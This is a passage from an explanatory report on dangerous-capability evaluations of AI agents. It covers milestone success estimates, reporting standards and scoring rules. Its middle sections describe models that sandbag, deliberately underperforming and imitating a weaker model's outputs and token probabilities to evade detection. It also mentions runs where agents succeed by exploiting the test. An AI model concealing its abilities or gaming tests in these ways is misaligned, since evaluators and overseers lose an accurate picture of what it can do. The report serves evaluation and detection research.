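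The milestones are checkpoints 6, 8, 9 and 10. In 50 runs of each stage, the agent passed 25, 20, 10 and 5 times, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%. The complete runs support the pass rates for the first two stages, since 10 of 20 reached checkpoint 6 and 4 of those 10 reached checkpoint 8. But the estimate leaves out successes by other routes, and it may be too high if the later stages started from unrealistically clean states.

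The evaluator can conclude that the model rarely or never finishes the task unaided in this set-up, and that its success rate is very probably below 14%. This does not show that the task is out of reach, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 33% of the time if the success rate per attempt were 0.4%, and almost always if it were 14%.

Most of the uncertainty lies between 0.4% and 14%, and additional complete runs would narrow it most. If 80 more complete runs in the same set-up all failed, the upper limit would fall to 3%. Eighty more runs of the last stage would only cut the standard error of the milestone estimate from 56% to 45% of its value, and would not test other routes. If the success rate is 0.4%, the 80 complete runs would have a 27% chance of including a success. About 16 of them would also reach checkpoint 8 unaided, which would provide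 realistic starting states for the later stages.

Before paying for these runs, the evaluator should read the four earlier runs that stopped at checkpoint 8. If they ran out of tokens, the next 80 runs should have a larger token budget. The evaluator then can't pool the new runs with the first 20, so 80 failures would give an upper limit of 3.7% for the new set-up.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

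Weak elicitation, a fault in the test, could make all four signals in the example misleading. Pimpale and colleagues' 2025 forecasting study, which Starace cites, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on SWE-bench Verified as 33% with low elicitation and 62% with high.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means that a model conceals what it can do. It might do so to appear safe, or because someone trained it to. The two problems affect the signals differently:

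| Signal | Weak elicitation | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, tests passed, progress, grader scores | Usually too low | Too low, and may match a weaker model's results |
| Milestone estimate | Too low, because losses at each stage multiply | Too low if the model holds back at any stage |
| Help needed | Too high, unless a hint supplies what the set-up lacked | Too high, because the model can ignore hints |
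| Log-probability of the right answer | Too low if the prompt is poor or reasoning is off | Too low if training has changed the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | May stay high while success falls | Can be any number |

If weak elicitation cuts the success rate at each of four stages by a fifth, the milestone estimate falls by 59%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators can detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the two underperformers. Using transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activations, it classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. When it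 could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

The underperforming models were harder to catch when they had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and harder still when they imitated its token probabilities as well as its chosen tokens. Log-probabilities can therefore understate ability too.

Training worked much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration of the test, the underperforming models regained their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so a gain didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This ambiguity matters less for early warning, because the higher score is the better estimate of ability in either case.

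This remedy has limits. Demonstrations from other tests did not work, and an outside evaluator may be unable to train a closed model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own goals. The tests in their study had clear right answers, unlike many agent tasks.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can't judge any of this from a score alone, and developers often publish little more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) states that model reports, also called system cards, frequently omit basic details of method. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the standard template for these reports doesn't require developers to link each claimed capability to its benchmark, prompts and scoring settings.

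McCaslin and colleagues worked with 23 experts to write STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the limits on tokens or time, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They should also report results under other test conditions, or say that they didn't test any.

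Some disclosures help readers interpret the scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 report describes changing a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Readers therefore know not to compare its scores with published ones. AISI reports both the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones at each token budget and how many of ten runs finished. It also discloses that the test had no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so the results don't describe an attack on a well-defended company.

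To interpret a graded measure, a reader needs at least these details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of runs, and whether the score is the average or the best | Zero successes in 10 runs and in 1,000 runs support very different upper limits |
| Budget, and what counts towards it | A low limit can hide what newer models can do |
| Scaffold, tools and help given | The same model can score very differently with another scaffold |
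| Scoring rule, and the score for doing nothing | Different rules give different scores for the same run |
| Treatment of cheating | A success may come from an exploited test |

McFadyen and colleagues state that their token budgets include input, output and reasoning tokens but leave out those used by AI graders. They also warn that their scores aren't comparable with published ones, because they used larger budgets and at most 100 tasks per benchmark.

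The scoring rule can change a result completely. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, defines four scores for the same run. Suppose a task has three checkpoints with 2, 4 and 14 steps, and an agent gets 0, 3 and 14 of them right:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints fully correct | 33% |
| Average share of steps correct within each checkpoint | 58% |
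| Share of all steps correct | 85% |

A reader who sees only "85% progress" cannot tell that the agent failed the task and completed one of three checkpoints.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to handle cheating, because it gives the time horizon under three treatments of the suspect runs. Evaluators should also publish how many runs they excluded and why.

Some details, such as a working method for getting past safeguards, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.
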